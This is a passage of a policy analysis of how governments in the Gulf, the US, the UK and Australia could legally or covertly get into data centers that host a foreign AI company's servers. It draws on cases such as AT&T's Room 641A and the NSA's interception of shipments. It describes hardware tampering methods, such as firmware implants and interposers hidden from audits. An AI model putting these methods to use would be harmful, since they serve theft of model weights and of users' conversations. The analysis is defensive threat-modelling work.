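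Tern has a stronger claim on paper if the operator lets the officers in as a favor to the owner's family than if the law requires it. Operators' contracts usually excuse them for doing what the law requires, so letting the officers in voluntarily could be a plain breach of contract. But Tern would first have to discover the visit, and a government that wanted to protect the operator could probably produce a formal order once Tern complained.

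These links to the state suggest that informal access would be easy, but they are not evidence that anyone has asked for it. The owners also have commercial reasons to refuse. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Foreign customers would be much less interested if they learned that security officers had opened a tenant's server. This risk restrains the owners less if they think customers are unlikely to find out, and skilled tampering is hard to detect.

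The statutes matter more in foreign-owned data centers. In September 2024 the American operator Equinix opened its fourth facility in the UAE, and Amazon Web Services has committed $5.3 billion to build at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. To enter one of these, agents would need a legal power or a cooperative employee, and the head office abroad might hear of the visit and object.

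### Stargate UAE and Humain

OpenAI will probably have the largest known foreign workload in the region. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were apparently not yet running in late October, when EconoTimes said they were expected to operate in 2026. On November 17, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year".

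After Iran named the wider 5-gigawatt campus as a target, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for it. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single ten-square-mile campus.

This may make physical access harder to supervise. Several sites need more guards, technicians and contractors than one site does, and the American partners would need their own people at each site to watch them. Hardening a building against attack may help keep strangers out, but it doesn't keep out people the owner invites in.

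OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, which should at least put American companies in charge of the servers. But if Khazna's staff maintain the power supply, cooling and fire protection, they will need to enter the halls, and some of the cooling equipment may be very close to the racks. The American companies could escort them if the owner agrees and they have enough people on every shift.

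OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi are also growing. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies. Regional funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they bought shares in OpenAI, stealing from it would damage their own investment. They could also seek some of what they wanted openly, as customers or investors. But OpenAI might be slower to accuse an important investor if its engineers found something odd in a server.

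Humain's plans are larger than the Abu Dhabi campus. The company intends to build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in Saudi Arabia, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), and says the work is on schedule despite the war. It also plans to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and international investors. New investors might ask harder questions about security, but they would not necessarily get a say in who enters a data hall.

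### The dispute over model weights in the Gulf

In late 2024, before the Stargate UAE deal, Transformer asked researchers about the security of AI data centers abroad. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND expected it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights" there. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organization, thought China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models that companies trained abroad. One of his reasons was that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. The same concern applies to servers that only run trained models.

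U.S. officials and the companies reply that American operators and audits are enough to keep the technology safe. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the Abu Dhabi campus as part of a new technology framework between the U.S. and UAE governments. G42 has said it is cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and will not do business with companies on the American export-control list. The U.S. government can also attach security conditions to the chips it lets Gulf companies buy. Refusing to sell the chips might push Gulf states closer to China, as Transformer points out.

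Some of this disagreement comes from treating several different risks as one. Pilz described three ways a Gulf state could help China without stealing any model weights. It could smuggle chips to China, rent computing power to Chinese customers, or train models and send them there. American operators and audits work well against these risks, because an auditor can count the chips, and an American company running the servers can refuse a customer or notice a very large training job.

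China could also steal weights directly from a Gulf data center, by hacking it or recruiting a technician. American operators also reduce this risk if they vet their own staff and limit what local contractors can do. The host state has a strong reason to cooperate, because it could lose future deliveries of American chips if China stole the weights.

Theft by the host state is harder to prevent because the people who are supposed to help protect the site might want access themselves. An audit that counts chips wouldn't find altered firmware, and agents could remove an interposer before an announced visit. American employees must also obey Emirati law while in Abu Dhabi. Their main advantage is that they are harder to keep quiet. An engineer who will fly home in a month can tell her employer about a strange visit after she leaves, even if secrecy rules forbade it while she was there.

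MENA Rights Group documents the State Security Apparatus's pursuit of critics, activists and journalists. An agency with those priorities might be more interested in what people type into a chatbot than in the model weights. Audits designed to keep chips and models away from China would do little to protect those conversations.

Theft by the host could also leak the model to China. If a Gulf agency copied the weights for its own use, it would keep the copy in its own laboratory, where no American auditor could check how well it was protected. China could then steal the model from the agency without having to get into the data center.

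## United States, United Kingdom and Australia: secret orders to operators

Foreign companies also rent servers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, where intelligence agencies can make secret demands of data-center operators. The main difference from China and Russia is that many of these demands need approval from someone outside the agency, and an operator that objects can go to a court or tribunal. An American company challenged a demand in court in 2022 and won, but Congress then widened the law to cover more companies.

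The American orders in the table come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the British ones from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and the Australian ones from a 2018 assistance law.

| Order | Who must help | What it can demand | Who approves | Secrecy | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 702 directive | Communications and cloud companies; since 2024, most others with access to communications equipment | Help in collecting a target's communications | Attorney General and intelligence director; a court approves the yearly program | The directive requires it | Court order, then contempt |
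| US: physical search order | Landlords, custodians and others named in the order | Help with a secret search | A judge | The order requires it | Contempt |
| UK: equipment interference warrant | Telecoms operators, broadly defined | Help in interfering with equipment | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Injunction |
| UK: technical capability notice | The same | A lasting ability to carry out later warrants | The same | The recipient may not reveal it | Injunction |
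| Australia: technical assistance notice | Communications and online services, and their suppliers | Help the company can already give | Head of the security agency or a police force | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Fine of about A$10 million at 2018 values |
| Australia: technical capability notice | The same | Building a new ability to help | Two ministers | The same | The same |

### How Section 702 works

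Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States and without a court order for each person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification setting out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve a certification for up to a year, and its orders are secret when issued. The agencies then pick the targets themselves and send companies written orders called directives.

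A target doesn't have to be suspected of anything. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee that foreign intelligence need only be a significant purpose of the collection, and that the term includes information related to American foreign affairs. Goitein is a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants to restrict the program. She listed four topics that the certifications cover: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the international drug trade. There were 89,138 targets in 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 for 2025.

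Most of this collection needs no access to a tenant's servers. An email company, for example, receives a target's address and hands over the messages to and from it. Agencies also scan traffic on the main internet cables for such addresses. But intelligence agencies have also worked inside operators' buildings, including in AT&T's Room 641A and at the Frankfurt internet exchange.

### The company that won in court

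A directive binds only an "electronic communication service provider". In 2022 an unnamed company argued that it didn't meet this definition for some of the services its directive covered. The court agreed and modified the directive, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government appealed and lost in 2023, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirms in *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion*.

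The published opinions don't reveal what the company does. NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill* cites sources who say the service was a data center. The service fell outside the definition because it didn't itself let users send or receive electronic messages.

If Tern's hall were in Virginia, the old definition would probably have included its cloud provider, because it covered telecoms carriers and providers of remote computing. The local firm would have had a much better argument for refusing, because it supplies only the building, power and cooling.

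Congress removed most of the basis for that argument in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. According to the official text on govinfo, the definition now includes any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The local firm clearly has such access, as does the maintenance contractor, and perhaps the port authority if it has a key. The definition also covers these companies' employees and custodians, so a directive could go to the shift manager.

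As Goitein explains, the law exempts only hotels, residential buildings, food service establishments, and community facilities such as libraries and hospitals. It does not exempt data centers or commercial landlords. The drafters added the four exceptions after critics pointed out how many businesses an earlier version would have covered.

Officials said they would use the new wording narrowly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) says that Congress intends it only for the type of service in the court case and that the number of companies concerned is "extremely small". The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of them and a report every six months. Goitein replies that the promise of narrow use doesn't bind the current administration or later ones. This seems right because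 the limit is not in the statute.

Senators proposed using the 2025 intelligence bill to restrict the new category of electronic communication service provider to the service in the court case. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* reproduces the proposal. Despite that title, Congress apparently dropped it, since a March 2026 bill still included a repeal of the wider definition.

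### Could a directive open a server?

Section 702 requires companies to provide all the information, facilities or assistance needed to acquire a target's communications, while keeping the work secret and disrupting their service as little as possible. It doesn't mention entering a building or changing hardware, but "facilities" and "assistance" could cover either if it is needed to acquire the communications.

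Goitein argues for that reading on practical grounds. An email company can find and hand over one person's messages, but many of the businesses that the 2024 wording covers can't. Their only option may be to let National Security Agency (NSA) staff reach the equipment, along with everyone else's communications on it. The local firm in Virginia is in this position, because it has no password to Tern's servers. The dropped Senate proposal also supports that reading. It would have required the government to tell the court "the type of equipment to be accessed, the nature of the access" and the help it wanted, so its drafters evidently expected some directives to involve access to equipment.

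A directive could therefore plausibly get agents into the hall, and perhaps let them attach a device to a server, but they would be more limited in what they could lawfully take. If a target in Cairo uses Tern's chatbot, Section 702 covers the text he sends because it is a communication. It applies less clearly to the model weights. Tern is a foreign company, so an agency could try to make Tern itself the target and treat the upload of the weights as a communication, but it would still have to connect this to one of the four certified topics. Section 702 gives no basis for changing the chatbot's answers, because that isn't acquiring anything.

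Other parts of FISA cover physical entry explicitly. Applicants for electronic surveillance under Title I must state whether agents need to physically enter a place. Title III allows secret physical searches, and a judge can order a landlord or custodian to help with one. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* describes a 2021 ruling that approved two FBI applications for such searches of foreign targets. These powers require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An ordinary Canadian company wouldn't usually qualify, but a state-owned AI company from the Gulf might if its government directs and controls it.

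### Section 702 after June 12, 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, because Congress didn't renew it. Collection continues because the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, so the program can run until March 2027. Companies that comply with directives also remain legally protected.

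Companies can still challenge an existing directive. If a company doesn't comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and the court can hold a company that disobeys its order in contempt. Defense One (2026) reports that the court typically has up to 30 days to rule on such a request. A company that refused because the statute had expired would probably lose. Yahoo made that argument in 2008, during a gap between Section 702 and its predecessor, and the court ruled that Yahoo's directive remained valid.

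It is less clear whether agencies can add new targets under the old certifications. Defense One calls this a more immediate concern than existing collection. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* that the lapse "clearly is not" a horrific risk, but that Congress was irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

Several bills would bring Section 702 back. The House bill H.R. 8035 would extend it unchanged. The U.S. Congress' *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (2026) would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans and would narrow the provider definition. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would extend Section 702 for four years, repeal the 2024 definition and have the court supervise demands for technical assistance.

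By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of them, and the dispute was over timing as well as content. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. A coalition of privacy groups opposed that plan because the next Congress is more likely to add safeguards (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still treated the question as open.

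If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate Title I order for each target once the certifications expire. That would better protect Tern's foreign users, because a judge would have to find probable cause against each one the government targeted. But the chairs of two Senate committees have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

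### Britain's equipment interference warrants

British law comes closer than Section 702 to describing tampering. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, an equipment interference warrant lets an agency interfere with equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment or any other information, which is broad enough to include model weights. The interference can be remote, such as planting software, or physical. Officers who need to enter a building secretly may also need a property warrant, which a minister can issue under the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

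The warrant must be for obtaining something, so it would not by itself justify changing a chatbot's answers for some other purpose. The agency must also show that the interference is proportionate and necessary for national security, fighting serious crime, or economic interests relevant to national security. An agency that wanted a Canadian company's weights only to help a British competitor would have trouble meeting that test.

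A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect. Commissioners hold or have held high judicial office. They review whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable, much as a court reviews a government decision. In urgent cases, work can begin before approval, but a commissioner must decide within three working days.

If Tern's hall is near London, the duty to assist falls on "telecommunications operators". The Act's definition includes anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the UK, and it covers services that help people create or store communications. The cloud provider is almost certainly an operator, and the local firm probably is too if it runs the building's network. An operator must take every step that officers notify it of, unless the step isn't reasonably practicable. Loading altered firmware onto a server is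 quite practicable for a cloud provider that manages its own servers.

A technical capability notice prepares an operator for such requests. It can require the operator to maintain equipment or facilities for carrying out warrants quickly, and to be able to remove encryption that the operator applied itself. This duty doesn't cover encryption that Tern applies with its own keys. The notice looks a little like Russia's SORM, but it doesn't authorize any collection, and the agency still needs a warrant or other authorization.

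Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the operator, consider the notice's cost and technical feasibility, and get a commissioner's approval. The operator can then ask for a review, in which the minister must consult a technical board and a commissioner. The operator doesn't have to comply with the disputed part during the review.

Amendments in 2024 made it harder for operators to avoid these duties. While a review is under way, an operator may not make changes that would reduce its ability to assist. The government can also give a separate notice requiring an operator to warn it before changing a service in ways that might affect that ability. This notice doesn't need a commissioner's approval. Under such a notice, a cloud provider might have to tell the government before running all its tenants' workloads, including AI workloads, in trusted execution environments. The amendments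 also covered more of the companies behind multinational services and made capability notices expire after two years unless the minister renews them.

The recipient of a capability notice may not reveal that it exists. Disclosing an equipment interference warrant without permission is punishable by up to five years in prison. Some details can still become public. In February 2025, after press reports that Apple had received a capability notice, the company withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users. Apple then went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep even the bare details of the case secret, though it didn't confirm the reports.

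### Australia's notices and its ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's 2018 law is the most specific about what a company might have to do. The help it lists includes removing encryption that the company applied, installing or using software or equipment, helping agents reach facilities and devices, and changing a service. The ordinary meaning of those words would cover installing a board in a server in Sydney.

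The law applies to any company that provides an online service with at least one user in Australia, and to companies whose services support it. It would probably cover Tern, its cloud provider and the local firm. They could receive three kinds of demand.

A technical assistance request is voluntary, and a company that agrees to help gains protection from civil lawsuits. ASIO (the domestic security agency), the police, and Australia's foreign intelligence and signals agencies can all make one. A technical assistance notice is compulsory, but it covers only help that the company can already give. ASIO's head or the chief of a police force can issue one without a judge's approval. A technical capability notice requires the company to build a new capability. The Attorney-General issues it with the communications minister's approval.

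Before giving a capability notice, the Attorney-General must normally consult the company for at least 28 days. The company can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to report on whether the notice is lawful and reasonable. The Attorney-General must consider their report but doesn't have to follow it. The company can also ask a court to review the notice's legality.

No notice or request may make a company build a systemic weakness into encryption or other electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The law defines such a weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. It excludes a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person, provided this doesn't endanger other people's information.

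Whether this ban protects Tern depends on the method. An order to weaken the attestation of every server the cloud provider runs would almost certainly breach it. A device in one rack is harder to classify. Thousands of people may use that rack, and a device that reads the server's memory exposes all their conversations. But the legal test is whether the weakness creates a material risk that an "unauthorised third party" could get the information. ASIO could argue that only its own officers can read what the device collects.

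A notice also can't require a company to do something for agents that they would normally need a warrant to do, unless they have that warrant. The warrant may be easy to get, however. ASIO can ask the Attorney-General for a computer access warrant, and no judge has to approve it. The warrant can let ASIO officers enter premises, alter data on a computer, take the machine away for a time and hide what they did. They must not materially interfere with other people's lawful use of the computer unless the warrant's purpose requires it.

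Under the 2018 law, a company may have to help hide a covert operation, but a notice can't require it to make a false or misleading statement for that purpose. The shift manager in Sydney could therefore refuse to log maintenance that didn't happen, though he could presumably still be told to write nothing in the log.

### The critics and the governments

Critics of Section 702 object to the number of companies it now covers and don't trust the agencies to follow the rules. According to Goitein, NSA staff with access to a company's equipment would be on their honor to take only the communications of valid targets. She also cites many violations. In March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of FISA data. A review of one NSA office found at least 571 errors in choosing targets. A September 2024 court opinion has six redacted pages about reported intentional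 violations, which the court said were still only allegations.

The government replies that the program targets only foreigners abroad, that a court approves its procedures and that Congress receives regular reports. It also says compliance has improved. By the FBI's own count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein notes that the Justice Department's inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were entirely in the past, and that nobody knows the full number of searches in 2024 because the FBI didn't track those made with one of its tools. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) defends the program by quoting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security".

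Most of this argument concerns Americans. The fall in FBI searches doesn't show how agencies treat a Canadian company, and the rule against targeting people in the United States doesn't protect users in Cairo. The 571 targeting errors are more relevant to Tern, because they suggest that the NSA collected some foreigners' communications without a good enough reason. Still, reviewers found these errors, and the court described them in an opinion that the government later released. This record is better evidence of oversight than anything in the Chinese statutes, though it covers only the errors that reviewers noticed.

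Critics of the Australian law object that agencies and ministers can issue compulsory notices without a judge's approval. In 2020 Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor recommended that an independent body approve them. The government defends the law by citing the tests for each notice, the ban on systemic weaknesses and annual reporting, but the published figures cover police notices but not ASIO's. British ministers can answer the objection more strongly because commissioners approve both warrants and capability notices.

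### What differs from China and Russia, and for whom

When officers bring a directive to a data center in Virginia, the shift manager can call the company's lawyer, and the company can challenge the directive. It risks contempt only if it disobeys a court. In China the law gives an operator no way to delay an entry while it complains, and in Russia the FSB can search an operator's data through SORM without showing the operator anything. The American, British and Australian rules also make it riskier for an agency to ask for something outside its legal powers, because an operator might refuse and a judge or commissioner might agree with the operator.

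These limits work only if the operator uses them. Tern can't challenge an order it doesn't know about, and an operator has little reason to spend money on a secret lawsuit for a tenant. Operators that comply are also protected from lawsuits, which makes cooperation easier. Yahoo and the unnamed company of 2022 did go to court, but secrecy rules make it impossible to know how many others complied without objecting. A win may not last either, since Congress changed the definition about a year after the government lost its appeal.

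Foreign users have better legal protection in Britain than in the other two countries. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that British surveillance carried out in Britain can violate the privacy rights of people who live abroad. They can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal if they have some reason to suspect that an agency has spied on them.

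In the United States, even the reform bills offer most foreigners little protection. The Government Surveillance Reform Act's limits on searches cover only American citizens and residents, and anyone else known or believed to be in the country, so the agencies could still search the conversations of Tern's users in Cairo or Toronto without a warrant. The bill's less-discussed provisions would help Tern more. Repealing the 2024 definition would restore the local firm's argument for refusing, and if a court supervised technical assistance, a judge might learn what the agency plans to do to a server.

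## Recorded cases of states working inside operators' buildings

Few cases of intelligence services working inside operators' buildings are public, and most involve telephone and internet companies, not data centers that rent out servers. In most of the known cases, the state copied traffic. Apple's case in China concerns stored data and the keys to it. In the clearest case of altered hardware, the changes were made before the machines reached any operator.

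### Traffic: a locked room in San Francisco

In the summer of 2002, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, opened the office door to a visitor from the NSA. He said in Frontline's *Mark Klein*, an interview for American public television, that by January 2003 workmen were finishing a secret room, number 641A, in another AT&T building nearby. Only one manager, whom Klein understood to have NSA clearance, could enter, even though the union contract gave ordinary technicians the job of servicing the kind of equipment inside.

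According to wiring documents Klein later found, technicians cut into 16 high-speed links between AT&T's network and other companies' networks in February 2003. They inserted splitters, which divided the light in each fiber and sent a copy of the signal down a second cable to the locked room.

Klein learned this largely by luck. After he moved to the building in October 2003, a colleague about to retire showed him the splitter cabinet. Someone had also left one of the wiring documents on top of a router. The splitters weakened the signal and caused faults. When Klein discussed the problem by phone with a technician in the east of the country, she mentioned the same trouble in Seattle, San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose.

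Klein kept quiet for more than two years, partly because he feared for his job. He retired in May 2004, and on January 20, 2006 he took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Unlike the manager who had the key, Klein had no security clearance, so he thought the government couldn't punish him for speaking.

According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, the agency asked companies to help with a surveillance program that President Bush had authorized in October 2001. Its officials told the companies that taking part was voluntary. By December 2006 the NSA had sent five companies 147 letters requesting assistance. One company asked in 2003 for a written legal opinion and an instruction to comply, and the Attorney General supplied both. Another stayed out because it feared being sued.

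The draft doesn't name the companies, but Scientific American's *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's "Extreme Willingness to Help"* explains that one company's market share matches AT&T's. The room probably operated under the same program, since the dates fit. If so, the best-known case of an intelligence agency working inside an American operator's building began with a request rather than a legal order.

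Court orders replaced the president's authorization in stages between 2004 and 2007. When a court began to supervise the collection of foreigners' communications in January 2007, the NSA went from monitoring 11,000 foreign phone numbers and email addresses to monitoring 3,000. The draft criticizes the paperwork, but the drop also suggests that outside approval limits what an agency does. Congress loosened the rules again within months. Its 2008 law also gave the companies immunity, which ended the lawsuit based on Klein's evidence.

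Later disclosures supported much of his account. EFF's *AT&T's Role in Dragnet Surveillance of Millions of Its Customers* estimated from the San Francisco evidence that AT&T had 15 to 20 such sites. According to NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, at least 17 of the company's internet hubs contained surveillance equipment.

The sources are less clear about who ran the equipment. EFF says that the NSA controlled the room, while a 2012 NSA presentation says that the agency does not "typically" have direct access to telecoms hubs and that the telecom company often filters the traffic first. Klein's account is consistent with both. He knew of only one person who worked in the room, an AT&T manager, and saw nobody stationed there.

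Snowden's documents also describe a case closer to Tern's. In 2012 AT&T helped the NSA carry out a secret court order to tap the internet line serving the United Nations headquarters. The UN was AT&T's customer for that line, much as Tern is its cloud provider's customer. But the order concerned a line, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone opened the UN's computers.

### Traffic: the Frankfurt exchange

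DE-CIX in Frankfurt is one of the world's largest internet exchanges, where hundreds of networks pass traffic to one another. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, has tapped it since 2009, according to Meister, a journalist at the news site Netzpolitik. The BND had earlier tapped Deutsche Telekom's cables in the same city with help from the NSA.

*Verpflichtung eines Telekommunikationsunternehmens zur Mitwirkung an Maßnahmen der strategischen Fernmeldeüberwachung* (2018), a judgment by Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), describes the method in unusual detail. Every month, DE-CIX gave the BND a list of its customers and the connection points they rented. The BND emailed back a table of the ones it wanted. DE-CIX could then either set its switches to copy the traffic to a connection that the BND rented, or cut the fiber that a customer rented and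 insert a splitter, as in San Francisco. Either way, the copies went to a BND data center.

Of these cases, the splitter comes closest to compelled tampering, because the operator physically altered a paying customer's line to obey an order. The splitter copied the signal but gave the BND no control over the customer's machines, so it was a much lesser form of tampering than an interposer in a server.

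The BND applied for surveillance orders on terrorism, arms proliferation and cyber threats. The interior ministry issued the orders for three months at a time, after an oversight commission approved them. The ministry then sent DE-CIX a separate order to help, so DE-CIX's management knew about the taps, and its staff did some of the work.

They also had doubts from the start. Klaus Landefeld, who sat on the operator's advisory board, set them out in slides for *G10, BNDG und der effektive Schutz vor Grundrechten*, a talk at the German hacker congress 35C3 in late 2018. One was that the BND couldn't reliably separate protected domestic traffic from the rest. In 2009 the Chancellery assured DE-CIX that everything was legal. According to Meister, the Chancellery later stopped both a parliamentary commission and the telecoms regulator from investigating.

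Landefeld described the taps to a parliamentary inquiry on March 26, 2015, a date that the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 43. Sitzung* (2015) confirms. DE-CIX sued the government the following year and lost on May 30, 2018. The court reviewed the order requiring DE-CIX to help with the surveillance, because that order affected how the company ran its business, and found it lawful. It refused to review the surveillance order itself, reasoning that a company that merely carries messages cannot claim its users' right to private communication and is not responsible to them for the surveillance.

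DE-CIX knew about the taps but couldn't challenge the reasons for them. Its customers' users, who lacked that knowledge, could bring a case about their own communications only if they could show that the surveillance had affected them. Landefeld said the court left about two thirds of his side's written arguments unexamined.

DE-CIX took the case to the Constitutional Court, where it was still pending in May 2020. That month, in a case brought by journalists' organizations, the court ruled that central parts of a separate law on the BND's foreign surveillance were unconstitutional. It also held that the German right to private communication protects foreigners abroad. DE-CIX (2020) said the ruling settled most of its objections in its favor. An operator in Germany can therefore litigate in public, which is rare, but users such as Tern's may wait many years for the result.

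### Traffic: Vodafone and TeliaSonera

In June 2014 Vodafone published a report on government demands in 29 countries, disclosing that a few of them require by law that agencies have a direct connection to the network. IHRB's *Vodafone's Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it "will not receive any form of demand" in those countries, because the agencies already have permanent access. Vodafone therefore couldn't count or object to their uses of that access.

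About six countries had direct access to Vodafone's network. SlashGear's *Vodafone admits "direct access" wiretaps by some governments* explains that the company had to either build the connection or let the government in to install it. Vodafone did not name the countries because it feared that governments would revoke its licences or prosecute its employees. The World Socialist Web Site's *Vodafone privacy report reveals state access to its networks* (2014) lists five countries whose laws allow such access, according to the report's appendix: Albania, Egypt, Hungary, Ireland and Qatar. These may not all be among the six, because a law can permit a connection that doesn't exist.

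Vodafone's disclosure is strong evidence that standing access exists, because the company had little to gain by inventing it. The disclosure provides little evidence about any particular building, and Vodafone didn't disclose when the connections began, which employees knew about them or what the agencies collected.

On April 18, 2012, the Swedish public broadcaster SVT aired an investigation of TeliaSonera, a Swedish-Finnish company with large businesses in the former Soviet Union (SVT's *Teliasonera cooperates with oppressive regimes*). Documents showed that security services had direct access to the company's networks and could control them remotely. The program covered Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

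In at least Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, the connection was a version of Russia's SORM. The Local's *TeliaSonera 'profits by helping dictators spy'* (2012) reports that governments often made access for their security services a condition of the company's contracts. An operator that signs such a contract agrees to the access before it builds anything, so it may have no later chance to refuse.

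Boing Boing (2012) quotes a description of "black boxes" that TeliaSonera let police and security services install in its operation centers. According to Access Now, a digital-rights group, security officers sat in the company's offices in Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan. Many employees must have known about this, and at least one whistle-blower spoke to journalists.

### Stored data and keys: Apple in Guizhou

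Apple's arrangement in China differs from these cases because the company announced it. On January 10, 2018, Apple told Chinese users of iCloud, its online storage service, that Guizhou-Cloud Big Data would start operating the service on February 28. Apple was complying with a Chinese law that took effect in 2017. *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data* (Reisinger, 2018) reports that Apple promised to keep the same security and not to build a backdoor.

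Guizhou-Cloud, the sole operator of iCloud in mainland China, belongs to the provincial government. Yicai Global's *Chairman of Apple's Sole iCloud Operator in China Is Probed by Regulators* (2025) reported that authorities were investigating the company's chairman, a former vice mayor of the provincial capital. State ownership raises the same problem here as in the Gulf.

The dispute is mostly about the keys that decrypt users' data. Early reports said that Apple had given them to Guizhou-Cloud, but Apple told 9to5Mac later in 2018 that it still held them. In May 2021, the New York Times's *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* reported that the keys were stored in the same Chinese data centers as the data, that state employees physically managed the computers, and that Apple had dropped the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China wouldn't allow it.

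Both accounts of the keys can be true, because a company can control a key through its software while the machine that holds the key is in someone else's building. Tern would be in roughly this position if it moved its key service from Canada to the host state.

Pollack and Kern (2021) report that the newspaper relied on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. They describe the arrangement as "potentially making it easy" for the government to get the data. This is evidence that the government had an opportunity to get the data, but not that anyone used it. The arrangement still matters for AI companies because Apple accepted these terms despite having far more bargaining power than most of them.

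### Altered hardware: equipment intercepted in transit

In the clearest public case of a state altering hardware, the NSA needed no help from an operator. Its internal newsletter *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (June 2010) described how the agency intercepted equipment on its way to buyers abroad. Staff took the packages to a secret location, opened them carefully, added a "beacon" that would later contact the agency, and sent them on. The newsletter mentions servers as well as routers, according to TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*.

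In an internal newsletter, the NSA called such operations some of the most productive that its hacking unit ran. In one case, a beacon made contact after several months, and the agency used it to explore the buyer's network. The account is reliable on these points because the agency was writing for its own staff, though a newsletter may well report successes more often than failures.

A leaked NSA catalogue suggests that the final step could take little skill. One product, listed as ready for immediate delivery, altered the firmware that starts a computer. A "non-technical operator" could install it from a USB stick while the machine was in transit, and a maintenance technician in a data hall could presumably install it the same way.

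The newsletter became public in May 2014 with a book based on Snowden's documents. A photograph showed people opening a box with the logo of the American manufacturer Cisco. Cisco objected publicly, as Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* recounts.

Tern therefore can't remove the risk of tampering by avoiding countries with strong entry powers, because any state that can access a shipment can alter a server before it reaches the host state. Seals would not help, because the engineer's photographs at installation would show a machine that someone had already opened and closed. Attestation might reveal changed firmware if the chip's report covers the part that changed.

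### How long the cases stayed secret

| Case | Began | Disclosed | Delay | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 641A | February 2003 | 2006 | About 3 years | A retired technician |
| UN headquarters' internet line | 2012 | 2015 | About 3 years | Reporters, from Snowden's documents |
| Frankfurt exchange | 2009 | March 2015 | About 6 years | The operator, at a parliamentary inquiry |
| Vodafone's direct connections | Not known | June 2014 | Not known | The operator |
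| TeliaSonera | Not known | April 2012 | Not known | Journalists, from documents |
| Apple's iCloud in China | February 2018 | January 2018; details in May 2021 | About 3 years for the details | Apple, then journalists |
| Intercepted shipments | June 2010 or earlier | May 2014 | About 4 years or more | A journalist, from Snowden's documents |

As far as the published accounts show, no customer discovered any of this by examining its own equipment or traffic. The information came from people on the operator's or the agency's side. Klein noticed a technical fault that a customer would have seen only as a poor connection, but he worked for the operator and could ask a colleague what the splitter was for.

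The delays of three to six years before disclosure come only from cases that became public. Cases that are still secret have longer delays, so the typical delay is probably longer.

### What missing cases can and cannot show

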